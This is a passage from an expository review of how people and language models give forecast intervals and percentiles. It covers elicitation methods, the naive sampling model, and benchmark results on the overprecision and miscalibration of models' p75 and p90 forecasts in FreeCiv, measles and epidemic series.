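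### Choosing the closer of two values

In More-Or-Less Elicitation, a method Welsh and Begg proposed, people choose between numbers instead of naming their own. A computer program starts with a deliberately wide range and draws two values from it at random. The participant picks the one she thinks is closer to the truth and says how sure she is, from 50% to 100%. If she is 100% sure that the truth is closer to 100 than to 200, the program removes everything above 150. After ten rounds, the values that remain are her range. The program also works out a best guess from the answers she was less sure of.

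In the experiment with circles on a screen, about 85% of these ranges contained the true number, against less than 30% for three methods in which people gave the limits themselves. But these ranges were 264 circles wide on average, compared with 72 to 84 for the other methods. The program started from a range of 0 to 400, and the true number was always between 100 and 300, so someone who answered "68 to 332" every time without looking at the screen would have matched that width and always been right.

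The participants did more than leave the range wide. Their calculated best guesses correlated at 0.64 with the true numbers, while the estimates from the other three methods had almost no correlation with them. People may well be better at comparing two numbers than at producing one.

Repetition may account for much of the gain in coverage. In a second experiment, Welsh and Begg showed people the same picture ten times, mixed in with thirty others, and asked for an ordinary range each time. The span from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum contained the true number 88.9% of the time, not significantly different from 91.2% for the new method. But giving the repeated ranges took 17 minutes, compared with three for the new method's comparisons.

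On factual questions, coverage was 72% with comparisons and 37% to 39% with direct estimates. Here too the starting range may have helped, because for ten of the fifteen questions it ran from zero to either two or five times the correct answer. A third of the questions asked for percentages, so everyone knew the answer lay between 0 and 100. On those questions, confidence exceeded coverage by about 20 points with comparisons, about the same as with the other methods.

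The last experiment is the most relevant because forecasters can't set the starting range from the correct answer. In it, Welsh and Begg asked 158 oil industry employees to forecast prices, share values and the weather 7 and 28 days ahead. Comparisons raised coverage by about 17 points at both horizons among the American staff, and by 17 points at 7 days and 27 points at 28 days among the British staff. Participants were supposed to be certain of their ranges, so the target was 100%. Comparisons cut the average shortfall from 25 points to around 7.

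This experiment also showed that a bad starting range limits coverage, however much the person knows. For the American staff, the program started from the current silver price plus or minus 5% for the 7-day forecast and 10% for the 28-day forecast. The price moved so much that some people could not have captured it whatever they chose, and Welsh and Begg left the silver questions out of the American results. SPIES is safer if it includes open-ended bins at both ends. Comparisons also took longer, at 90 seconds per factual question against 39 for a direct range and best guess. They produce a range of everything the person thinks possible, so deriving an 80% interval requires a further assumption about the shape of the distribution.

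### The naive sampling model

Judging a given range uses the same knowledge as producing one, so it is not obvious why judging should go better. In *The naïve intuitive statistician*, Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) propose that people accurately describe the cases they remember, but treat this small sample as if it were the whole population.

Hansson and colleagues illustrate the steps with the population of Burma. A person who doesn't know the figure recalls that Burma is in Asia and thinks of a few other Asian countries. To produce an interval, she takes its lower and upper bounds from the populations of those countries. To judge the probability of a given interval, she reports the share of those countries whose populations fall inside it.

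The cost of producing an interval from a small sample follows from the same reasoning as for the three remembered years of the balloon flight. Suppose she remembers n countries and reports the smallest and largest populations among them as her limits. If the n + 1 populations, including Burma's, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, Burma's falls outside her limits with probability 2/(n + 1), so

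probability that the range contains the answer = 1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With three countries, this is 50%, which matches Hansson and colleagues' computer simulation. With five it is 4/6, or 67%, with seven it is 75%, and she would need nineteen to reach 90%. But all the countries she remembers lie inside the range, so she may feel certain of it.

A second person, who remembers five different countries, might be asked to judge the range that the first person built from her five. Each country the second person remembers has a 67% chance of falling inside that range, just as Burma does. The share she reports will vary, but it will average 67%, which is correct. The first person can't see the problem from her own five countries because she fitted the range to them. In the simulation, people judging ranges were still slightly overconfident, because the country in question can never be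 among those they remember.

Hansson and colleagues tested the prediction with forty students. Twenty gave 50%, 75% and 100% intervals for the populations of countries, and the other twenty estimated the probability that each of those intervals contained the true population. As the model predicts, the students who gave intervals were extremely overconfident, while those who estimated probabilities showed almost no overconfidence.

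Later experiments support the idea that people draw a small sample when they hear the question. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found that a sample limited by short-term memory fitted the results of four experiments better than a stored impression of the whole distribution. Participants sometimes guessed values that they knew, when asked, were the least likely.

The model fits the results for different stated confidence levels less well. For a 50% interval based on four remembered cases, it predicts 34% coverage, very close to Block and Harper's 35%, because small samples tend to be both too narrow and off-centre. But a 90% interval should cover nearly the whole span of the sample, which for four cases contains the answer 60% of the time. Block and Harper's 90% ranges also had only 35% coverage, so something else must have kept them narrow, perhaps the wish to be informative.

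The model suggests that SPIES helps because each bin is a given range, so its probability should be about right on average. It also suggests that SPIES falls short because the researcher builds the interval from the bins with the highest probabilities, which are the ones where the forecaster's few remembered cases happened to fall. This again fits the interval to the sample. Narrow bins should make the problem worse because each covers less of the range around a remembered case, which would explain why twenty bins gave narrower intervals. Neither Haran's group nor Soll's tested this explanation.

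It also implies that people will judge their own intervals well only if they think of new cases. Someone who consults the same memories twice during the four-step procedure will end it as overconfident as she began. Haran and colleagues describe a method that Winman, Hansson and Juslin based on the advantage of judging intervals over producing them. A computer shows a range, the person gives its probability, and the computer widens or narrows the range until that probability reaches the required level. The final intervals were less overprecise than those people produced directly.

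### What expertise changes

The formula includes the number of cases a person remembers but not how much those cases differ. An expert may remember cases that are more like the one being forecast, and her range will then be narrower and closer to the truth. But if her short-term memory holds no more cases than anyone else's, her ranges will contain the true value only as often as other people's do.

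McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) found roughly this in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% ranges. Half of the 40 questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other.

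On questions about percentages, experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference that was not significant. The experts' ranges were better centred but also narrower, and the two effects almost cancelled out. On questions about other quantities, such as IBM's revenue, experts did somewhat better, with 43% against 36%. Their ranges were again better centred, but this time not narrower.

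These results make it less likely that expertise alone explains the 68% coverage in Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues' studies, but some kinds of knowledge may still help. In Block and Harper's first experiment, 50% ranges contained the true value 49% of the time for quantities that people had often seen, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, compared with 29% for unfamiliar quantities.

McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected coverage of 48% from novices and 75% from experts. They were nearly right about the novices but overestimated the experts' coverage by 31 percentage points.

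## What language models return when asked for a whole interval at once

Researchers usually ask language models for both ends of an interval in one reply. The best evidence on how well this works in forecasting comes from QuantSightBench. The answers to its 1,000 questions became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and Qin and Andriushchenko tested only models with a documented knowledge cutoff before that period.

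They asked for 90% intervals in three settings. A model saw only the question, or the question with some background, or it could also search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 as often as it liked before answering. None of the eleven models reached 90% coverage, even with search. These are the results for eight of them:

| Model, with search | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
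| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

If the intervals were correctly centred and the errors were normally distributed, Gemini's intervals would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to contain the answer 90% of the time, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times as wide. All eight models did better than the people whose 90% intervals typically contained the answer less than half the time, but those people mostly answered different questions from memory.

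Qin and Andriushchenko ask the model for three points, a "prediction interval (lower, median, upper)". In the prompt, they also call the model a calibrated forecaster and tell it to give wide intervals if it finds no relevant articles. They didn't try a version that asks for the two ends alone, so their results can't show whether asking for the median helps. Their two measures, coverage and the logarithmic interval score, both combine the two ends, and they don't report how many outcomes fell below the intervals and how many above.

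### Search, effort and the size of the answer

Background information generally improved coverage. Search improved it further, mostly for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. But coverage was about 86% when a model took one round of searching and thinking, and 65% when it took five. This is probably because models keep searching when a question is hard, not because the extra rounds did harm.

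Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Raising it from low to high increased the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65.4% to 72.6%, and the coverage of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by two or three percentage points. GPT-5.1's coverage was 77.1% at low effort, 78.4% at medium and 76.0% at high, which is within the variation expected by chance with 1,000 questions.

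Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found no such benefit when they asked models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. More reasoning effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but coverage didn't change significantly. These questions had fixed answers that the models could not look up, so the models may have had less to reason about than in a forecast with background information.

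Coverage also fell as the true values got larger. For outcomes between 1 and 10, most models in QuantSightBench had coverage above 80%. For outcomes above 100,000, most had coverage below 65%, and several had coverage below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale.

Part of this fall could be an artefact of sorting questions by their outcomes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives the same 90% interval for 100 similar questions, and five outcomes lie above it. Those five are the largest outcomes, so her coverage among the largest 5% is zero despite her perfect calibration. The effect should be weaker when questions range from interest rates to populations, because forecasters know roughly how large each answer will be. Sorting the questions by the model's median would avoid the problem.

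Qin and Andriushchenko found that models give wider intervals when their estimates are less accurate. They divided both the width of each interval and the error of its midpoint by the true value, so an unusually small true value makes both ratios large and creates some of the relationship automatically. The models probably do adjust their intervals to the difficulty of the question, but less well than this comparison suggests.

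### Older models and the stated level

A forecaster who understands confidence levels should give a wider interval at 95% than at 60%. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested whether two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, do this. They took almost 7,000 questions with numerical answers from existing finance, medicine and general knowledge collections, and asked the models for an interval at each of five stated confidence levels. The table shows coverage for GPT-4o-mini.

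| Questions | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17.0% | 16.1% | 18.3% | 19.0% | 21.1% |
| Medicine | 60.4% | 59.8% | 60.6% | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| General knowledge | 68.9% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed with the confidence level requested, and neither did GPT-3.5-turbo's. On general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini's intervals were too wide for 60% and much too narrow for 95%, so whether it counts as overconfident there depends on the level requested. When it reasoned step by step first, its average coverage rose to 67% on medicine and 80% on general knowledge, but still barely varied across the five levels.

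Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the stated level and the length of the interval. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because a few enormous answers dominate the raw lengths. Among the general knowledge questions, the largest answer is 9.8 trillion, about half the sum of all 1,606 answers.

Bahaj and colleagues measured the correlation between interval width and the stated confidence level, but on these questions that measure could hardly have distinguished a model that responds perfectly to the level from one that ignores it. For a normal curve, a perfect response would make the 95% interval 2.3 times as wide as the 60% interval. If widths were also proportional to the answers, one or two questions would account for almost all the variation in width, and the correlation would be only between 0.010 and 0.014. The correlations they found were between −0.007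 and 0.003, with standard deviations of up to 0.014 across repeated runs.

The flat coverage is better evidence because it counts every question equally, however large the answer. If the intervals had become 2.3 times as wide, they should have contained some of the answers they had missed, unless nearly all of those answers were very far outside the original intervals. That is unlikely for both models and all three sets of questions.

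The prompt may have contributed, however. It defines the lower bound as a number so low that there is "only" a (100 − c/2)% probability that the answer is below it, where c is the stated level. For a 90% interval, this gives 55% instead of the correct 5%. The mistake may be only in the published version of the prompt. If the models also received it, their instructions were contradictory, but the next sentence stated the required level correctly.

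The finance questions come from FinQA, a collection designed to test reasoning about companies' financial reports, but the published prompt has a place only for the question, not the report. Without the report, a model would often have to guess which company and year the question was about. Coverage of 6% to 21% is therefore a poor measure of financial reasoning. It is still a sign of overprecision, because a forecaster who lacks the necessary document should give an extremely wide interval.

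The two models gave somewhat wider intervals on harder sets of questions, even though asking for more confidence had little effect. Bahaj and colleagues divided the length of each interval by the larger of its two bounds, ignoring minus signs, which removes most of the effect of scale. By this measure, the intervals were widest for finance and narrowest for general knowledge.

### Newer models and the stated level

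Newer models do give wider intervals when asked for a higher confidence level. Qin and Andriushchenko found this in GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro when they asked for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. But the models didn't widen their intervals enough, so the gap between stated level and coverage grew as the level rose. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that models' 99% intervals for rough estimation problems contained the answer only 65% of the time on average.

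When the prompt left out the confidence level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. This shows that the models' default intervals are narrower than the ones they give when asked for 90%. The lower figures aren't in themselves a sign of overconfidence, because the prompt gave no level to compare the coverage with.

For GPT-5.4, stating the level also reduced the logarithmic interval score by 36%, from 11.44 to 7.32, while the number of misses fell by only 22%. Since the intervals became wider, which by itself raises the score, the remaining misses must have been less severe on average. Stating the level therefore seems worth doing even though the model doesn't reach it.

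Progress may not explain the whole difference between the older and newer models. Bahaj and colleagues asked exam-style questions with known answers, and their prompt may have been faulty. Nobody has given both generations the same questions and the same prompt at several levels.

A test that reverses the request supports the same conclusion, though. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) fixed the width of the interval and asked for its probability. They gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to predict the age at death and give the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the correct probability from US life tables.

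The models chose good centres for their intervals. The best possible predictions would have been within the allowed margin 56.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for models marketed for reasoning and 52.8% for ordinary chat models. The two groups differed more in the probabilities they stated, which averaged 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. Across all the models, confidence was too high for the one-year margin, averaging 34.2% when the correct figure was 9.6%. The models tended to be underconfident when the margin was wide.

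Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence increased with the difficulty of the question. If a model's intervals are well centred, a slope of 0 means that its confidence follows the true probability, and a slope of 1 means that its confidence does not change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it failed to adjust its probability to the width of the interval. This resembles GPT-4o-mini's failure to choose widths that suited the probability.

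People are better at judging a given interval than at producing one, and the reasoning models' averages in this test are much better than the coverage in QuantSightBench. The comparison doesn't show that fixing the width would improve models' forecasts, because life expectancy is well documented, unlike next year's silver market.

### Merging and revising intervals

Bahaj and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's intervals by using three answers to each question at the same stated level. They merged the answers, or showed them to the model and asked it to choose the best one and to propose a better one. The table gives average coverage over the five levels.

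| Method | Finance | Medicine | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interval | 18.3% | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| Average of three | 18.7% | 56.5% | 65.2% |
| Lowest lower and highest upper bound of three | 33.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| The model's choice among three | 18.1% | 60.6% | 67.5% |
| The model's new proposal | 14.9% | 51.0% | 58.9% |

Taking the outermost bounds widens the interval, so it necessarily raised coverage. With nine answers drawn from different stated levels, coverage was 55% on finance, 82% on medicine and 85% on general knowledge. Bahaj and colleagues didn't calculate an interval score, so it's not clear whether the gain justified the extra width.

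Averaging the bounds reduced coverage on two of the three sets, which is more surprising because averaging is one of the methods that helped with people's intervals. A likely reason is that the model sometimes gets the order of magnitude wrong. If two intervals run from 10 to 20 and a third from 1,000 to 2,000, the average runs from 340 to 680. A correct answer of 15 is inside two of the original intervals but far outside the average. Using the median lower bound and the median upper bound would give 10 to 20, but Bahaj and colleagues did not test this.

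Choosing among the three answers gave about the same coverage as taking one at random, so the model seems to have been poor at identifying its better intervals. Its new proposals were 3 to 9 points worse than the originals on all three sets. The prompt presented the three intervals as answers from a group of people and asked for the most likely one. Framing the task as finding a consensus may well lead a model to propose a narrower interval when it should propose a wider one, but without figures for the widths this is only a guess.

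### Intervals that are too narrow and intervals in the wrong place

Coverage can be low because an interval is too narrow or because it is centred in the wrong place. Suppose the outcome follows a normal curve and a forecaster's 90% interval has the right width, but its centre is one standard deviation too low. It will contain the outcome 74% of the time, the same as a correctly centred interval with 68% of the right width. Nearly all the misses for the off-centre interval are above it, and moving it up would fix the problem. The narrow interval has half its misses on each side and has to be wider.

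Claude Opus 4.6 achieved coverage of about 74% in QuantSightBench, which could result from intervals that are too narrow or from wide ones in the wrong place. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that some models give narrow intervals while others, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, give wide ones that still miss. They base this on Sonnet's moderate coverage and high interval score. But the score adds an interval's width to a penalty that grows with the distance of a miss, so narrow intervals with a few very distant misses can produce the same result.

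Moving a forecaster's intervals helps only if their centres are off in a predictable direction. If the centres are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and she can't tell which in advance, her intervals are too narrow for her accuracy.

Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models for 95% intervals for population statistics. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. On percentages from a US health survey, the models' estimates were predictably low, with a median of 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. Widening these intervals equally in both directions would eventually capture the true values, but would add a lot of useless width at the lower end.

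The prompts' wording may partly explain why the intervals in this study are narrow. One prompt asks for the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, with "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase refers to the error, often only a few percentage points, from interviewing a sample instead of the whole population. A model that gives this kind of interval hasn't included its own uncertainty about the percentage. Hobor and colleagues did not compare wordings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

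When current models estimate quantities from data, the main problem with their intervals seems to be that they are too narrow. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on invented stories with tables of data. In many of the tasks, the models had to write and run code to estimate how much one quantity in the story affects another, and for some of these effects they also had to give 95% intervals. Coverage was below 95%, and about three quarters of the misses were intervals centred on the true value but too narrow.

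In one task, the true effect was −0.121. The eight leading models all gave estimates within about 9% of this value, but their intervals missed it in all three attempts. In another task, the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated it at 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three attempts because it chose a different statistical adjustment each time. An interval based on just one of these adjustments leaves out the uncertainty about which one is right.

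These intervals come from statistical calculations, so Leban and colleagues' results don't apply directly to forecasts that a model makes by judgment. They do show that a model can estimate a quantity very well and still give a poor interval for it. GPT-6 Astra had the best results on questions with a definite right or wrong answer, but ranked fourth overall on the harder of the two exams because of its intervals.

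Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used simulated games to examine the same problem in forecasts. They ran eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game about rival civilizations, up to turn 60, then continued each game 1,000 times with different random events. This gave every question a distribution of outcomes, whereas a real event has only one. They showed 24 models a report on the game at turn 60 and asked for percentiles of later quantities. The intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained 90% of the outcomes, but they contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model.

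Lee and colleagues warn that this could be due to the intervals' location as well as their width. Location probably explains a large part of it. Most quantities in the game grow strongly after turn 60, and a simple rule that added the growth seen in other games to the current value had a far lower error than the best model (0.070 against 0.402). The rule had an advantage, since the models hadn't seen the other games. But that excuses only a badly placed centre, not a narrow interval, because a forecaster who knows that she lacks information should give a wider one.

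In FreeCiv, the upper percentiles were often too low because the models underestimated growth. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which more capable models extend a rising trend and place p90 far above the outcome when the trend breaks. A rule that always raised the upper bound would therefore help in FreeCiv but make this second error worse.

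## Percentile lists and which end of the interval fails

Upper percentiles that are too low in a strategy game, or too high when a trend breaks, are errors at one end of a forecast. Researchers could see them because they had asked models for percentile lists, in which each number has its own probability and its error can be measured separately.

### From five percentiles to a distribution

Suppose the forecaster of the silver deficit gives 90, 105, 120, 135 and 150 as her p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90. Her list puts 10% of the probability below 90, 15% between 90 and 105, 25% between 105 and 120, 25% between 120 and 135, 15% between 135 and 150, and 10% above 150. A common way to turn this into a distribution is to spread the probability evenly within each gap, which also gives probabilities for values she didn't list. For example, the chance of a deficit above 140 is 20%, which is the 10%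 above 150 plus two thirds of the 15% between 135 and 150.

The list doesn't show how far the last 10% extends above 150. It might stop at 160 or run to 500, so anyone who wants the full distribution has to assume something about the tails. Adding up the pinball losses of the five percentiles avoids the assumption, because each loss needs only one forecast and the outcome. These are the losses for two possible outcomes:

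| Percentile | Forecast | Loss if the deficit is 160 | Loss if the deficit is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p10 | 90 | 7.00 | 27.00 |
| p25 | 105 | 13.75 | 33.75 |
| p50 | 120 | 20.00 | 30.00 |
| p75 | 135 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| p90 | 150 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The p90 forecast has a loss of 9 for either outcome. It is 10 too low for the outcome of 160, at 0.9 per unit, and 90 too high for the outcome of 60, at 0.1 per unit. The average loss of p90 over many questions therefore depends on both how often outcomes exceed it and how far they are from it. The share of outcomes above p90, which should be 10%, does not depend on distance. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions, and have done so for language models.

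### The two ends of people's forecasts for trends

People treat the two ends of an interval differently when they forecast a trend. De Bondt (1993), in *Betting on Trends*, analysed nearly 38,000 forecasts of stock prices and exchange rates. Non-experts expected apparent trends to continue, but they also hedged. According to Muradoglu (2002), the intervals De Bondt's students gave in rising markets were skewed to the left, meaning the lower bound was further from the forecast than the upper bound. For example, a student who expected a share to go from 100 to 110 might have given a range of 90 to 118.

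In a rising market, then, the students set the upper end closer to their forecast than the lower end. This skew doesn't show whether the upper end was too close, because it only compares the bounds with the person's own forecast. Only a count of misses on each side can show which end failed. O'Connor and Lawrence (1989), in *An examination of the accuracy of judgemental confidence intervals in time series*, compared the overall calibration of people's intervals with that of statistical ones, but overall calibration doesn't show which end failed either.

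In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, 350 MBA students gave forecasts and intervals for series that differed in trend and randomness. Compared with intervals from a simple regression, the students' intervals changed strongly with the trend and too little with the randomness. When a trend is steady, the randomness should determine the interval's width, because the trend only moves its centre.

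### When fast growth breaks

The more capable language models don't seem to hedge like De Bondt's students. For *Is Capability a Liability?*, published in May 2026, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 28 models for p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90 of six quantities in 55 games of FreeCiv, at seven horizons. They compared the models' ranking on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with their ranking for accuracy. A correlation of +1 between the two rankings would mean that the more capable of any two models always forecasts better, and −1 that it always forecasts worse.

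The correlation between capability and accuracy, measured by CRPS, which grades the whole distribution, was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. Four of the six quantities often decline in the game. A civilization's treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games, and its territory, population and number of cities each fell in 35% to 48%. For these four, the researchers calculated the pinball loss of each percentile separately. The correlation between capability and the accuracy of p90 went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for p10 stayed flat.

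The flat result for p10 shows that capable models set it about as well as the others did, but it doesn't show whether any of them set it well. The reversal also depends a lot on the treasury. For the other three quantities together, the correlation between capability and CRPS at the longest horizon was −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public health measure reduces transmission. The models saw 60 days of unlabelled numbers and forecast 30 to 210 days ahead. The measure began somewhere between day 70 and day 149, so the history contained no trace of it. Across 27 models, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. For a control, the researchers used series that grow in a straight line and then drop, and the correlation was +0.61. (One appendix gives +0.52 for this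 control and another describes it as null. The figures disagree about how much capability helped, but none of them suggests that it hurt.)

A mistaken extrapolation produces a much larger error when growth compounds. A curve that doubles every ten days is about two million times higher after 210 days, whereas a straight line extended over the same period is wrong by a much smaller factor. In a further test on real episodes of hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s. Its response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its median still followed the trend and was roughly seven million times the eventual value.

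However, growth was certain to break in every simulated epidemic, and the researchers chose their real series on COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation because growth had already reversed in them. In such a collection, any forecaster who allows for further growth looks bad, even if growth usually continues elsewhere. The negative correlations on these series show which models lose most when a trend breaks, but not how often a model's p90 is too high in ordinary use.

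For a fairer sample, the researchers used weekly measles case counts from US states for seasons beginning in 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. They kept 1,339 seasons, requiring a peak of at least 50 cases but not otherwise selecting for severity. Each model saw 12 weeks of counts from the start of the rise and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. The correlation for CRPS fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. The correlation for p90 fell from +0.63 at two weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks, while the correlation for p10 changed comparatively little. The correlations did not reverse for influenza, which grew less explosively.

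### Upper percentiles that are too low

In a November 2026 study that shares three authors with *Is Capability a Liability?*, Lee and colleagues report what looks like the opposite error. They counted how often outcomes exceeded the models' p75. This should happen at most 25% of the time, and less often if some outcomes equal p75 exactly, as can happen with whole numbers. The table gives averages over 24 models for FreeCiv and 28 for measles.

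| Measles, weeks ahead | Outcomes above p75 | FreeCiv, turns ahead | Outcomes above p75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 30 | 58.9% |
| 4 | 68.6% | 60 | 69.1% |
| 8 | 81.0% | 90 | 62.4% |
| 12 | 85.0% | 120 | 61.1% |
| 16 | 84.7% | 150 | 55.8% |
| 20 | 82.3% | – | – |

The FreeCiv figures come from only eight games, but the result doesn't depend on one or two of them. When Lee and colleagues resampled the games, the figure for 150 turns stayed between 49.5% and 60.8%. This is consistent with the low coverage of the models' p5 to p95 intervals in the same games, although a count at p75 can't show how many of the outcomes outside those intervals were above p95.

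The error did not affect every kind of question. When models forecast how many wonders (great buildings such as the Great Wall) the civilizations would complete within 150 turns, only 8.2% of outcomes were above p75, so p75 was too high for those forecasts. Lee and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They started from the idea that the models' p25 was too high, which the data did not support overall, and found the error at p75 during wider checks. The finding therefore needs a new test, though an error this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

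The measles figures probably exaggerate the problem. Lee and colleagues point out that the series include only sufficiently large outbreaks, and that the choice of starting points before the peak relied on data from the complete season. A model that saw 12 unlabelled numbers couldn't know that a sizeable peak was certain to follow, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would have set p75 too low on more than a quarter of these series. This also applies to the measles results in *Is Capability a Liability?*, which come from the same 1,339 seasons.

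### Many low bounds and a few enormous ones

The two results look contradictory because one concerns how often p90 or p75 was too low and the other concerns how heavily the errors were penalized. An appendix to *Is Capability a Liability?* gives the missing counts, again as averages over the models. The FreeCiv column covers forecasts at the longest horizon for the four quantities that often decline, and the measles column covers forecasts 16 weeks ahead.

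| Share of outcomes below | Correct share | FreeCiv | Measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| p50 | 50% | 44% | 10% |
| p90 | 90% | 61% | 21% |

The p90 was too low on average in these forecasts as well. On measles, 79% of outcomes were at or above p90, which agrees with the 84.7% that Lee and colleagues found above p75 at the same horizon. More capable models came closer to having the correct 90% of outcomes below p90, and the correlation between capability and that share was +0.53 for FreeCiv and +0.54 for measles. But the models with the better-calibrated p90 had the larger pinball loss.

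An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten series all end at 100. One model gives a p90 of 80 for each, so every outcome exceeds it, and the average loss is 18. Another gives 80 for seven series, 110 for two and 10,000 for one. Only 70% of the outcomes exceed its p90, which is closer to the correct 10%, but its average loss is about 112, almost all of it from the single forecast of 10,000.

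The measles figures require a similar difference in size between overshoots and shortfalls. The penalty is 0.1 per unit for an overshoot and 0.9 for a shortfall, so if 21% of forecasts overshoot and 79% fall short, the overshoots must be about 34 times as large on average for the total penalties to be equal. That is quite possible with case counts, because a shortfall can't be larger than the outcome itself, while an exponential extrapolation has no such limit. At 16 weeks, three Mistral models had an average CRPS of around 390 to 420 cases, among the lowest of all. For o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, the average was above 100,000.

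The researchers explain that a high p90 helps in the rare severe season but hurts more in the routine seasons, when outcomes stay low. For measles, their counts don't support the claim that low outcomes are routine, since 79% of outcomes were at or above the average model's p90. Overshoots were the exception, and a minority of very bad forecasts seems to have produced the negative correlation.

Another calculation in the same study supports this reading. The researchers used the FreeCiv percentile lists to derive the probability that each outcome would exceed a fixed threshold, as with the 20% chance of a silver deficit above 140. They graded these probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. More capable models did better on this score, with a correlation of +0.50, but worse on CRPS for the same lists, with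 a correlation of −0.51. The Brier score for one question can't exceed 1, so a p90 that is a million times too high raises the score hardly more than one that is much too high.

The counts also suggest different repairs. In FreeCiv, the median was nearly right, but only 17% of outcomes fell between the median and p90, where 40% belong, so the upper half of the forecast needed stretching. On measles, 90% of outcomes were at or above the median, so the whole list needed to move up. The interval from p10 to p90 contained between 11% and 21% of the measles outcomes, since at most 10% can have been below p10. Misses above the interval outnumbered misses below it by at least seven to one, so widening it equally at both ends would waste most of the extra width.

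Neither repair deals with the enormous overshoots. Raising every p90 by the same proportion would cover more of the outcomes that now fall above it, but would make the worst forecasts worse. An upper limit based on what is physically possible, such as the population of the state, would remove the most extreme values, but the models had only unlabelled numbers, so they couldn't have worked out that limit.

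### Why capability helped in one set of games and hurt in the other

On FreeCiv there is a real disagreement about capability. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of +0.59 between capability and accuracy on questions with numerical answers, and it was positive at every horizon. The designs differ in several ways:

| | *Is Capability a Liability?* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 55 | 8 |
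| Outcomes per question | 1 | 1,000 |
| Percentiles | 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 | 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 |
| Models | 28 | 24, including newer ones |
| Capability and accuracy | +0.67 at the shortest horizon, −0.42 at the longest | +0.59 over all horizons |

The questions are probably the main reason. Lee and colleagues asked 300, of which 189 were about running totals since turn 60, such as the number of cities captured, and 51 were about numbers of known technologies. These totals can't collapse after a period of growth. Only 45 questions were about population, territory or number of cities, and none was about the treasury, which had contributed most to the reversal. *Is Capability a Liability?* also found that more capable models tended to forecast technology and the overall score better, though the correlations were weak, and these are the two quantities that rarely decline.

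The scoring may also have contributed. Lee and colleagues divided the error on each type of question by a typical range of outcomes, so that types with large numbers would not dominate the average. But the other study's reversal on the four declining quantities also appeared with scaled errors, at −0.49, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation.

The replays matter more for judging single forecasts than for judging averages. If a model's p90 for a civilization's treasury was 2,000 and the treasury ends at 200, it takes many continuations of the game, such as a thousand, to tell whether the forecast was foolish or the civilization was unlucky. Averages over many games don't need replays because luck mostly cancels out, and 55 games cover far more starting positions than eight. Replays are also a demanding standard because they start from the complete saved game, while the models saw only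 a report. A sensible forecaster with only the report would spread her percentiles more widely than the replayed outcomes.

### What the way of asking may have contributed

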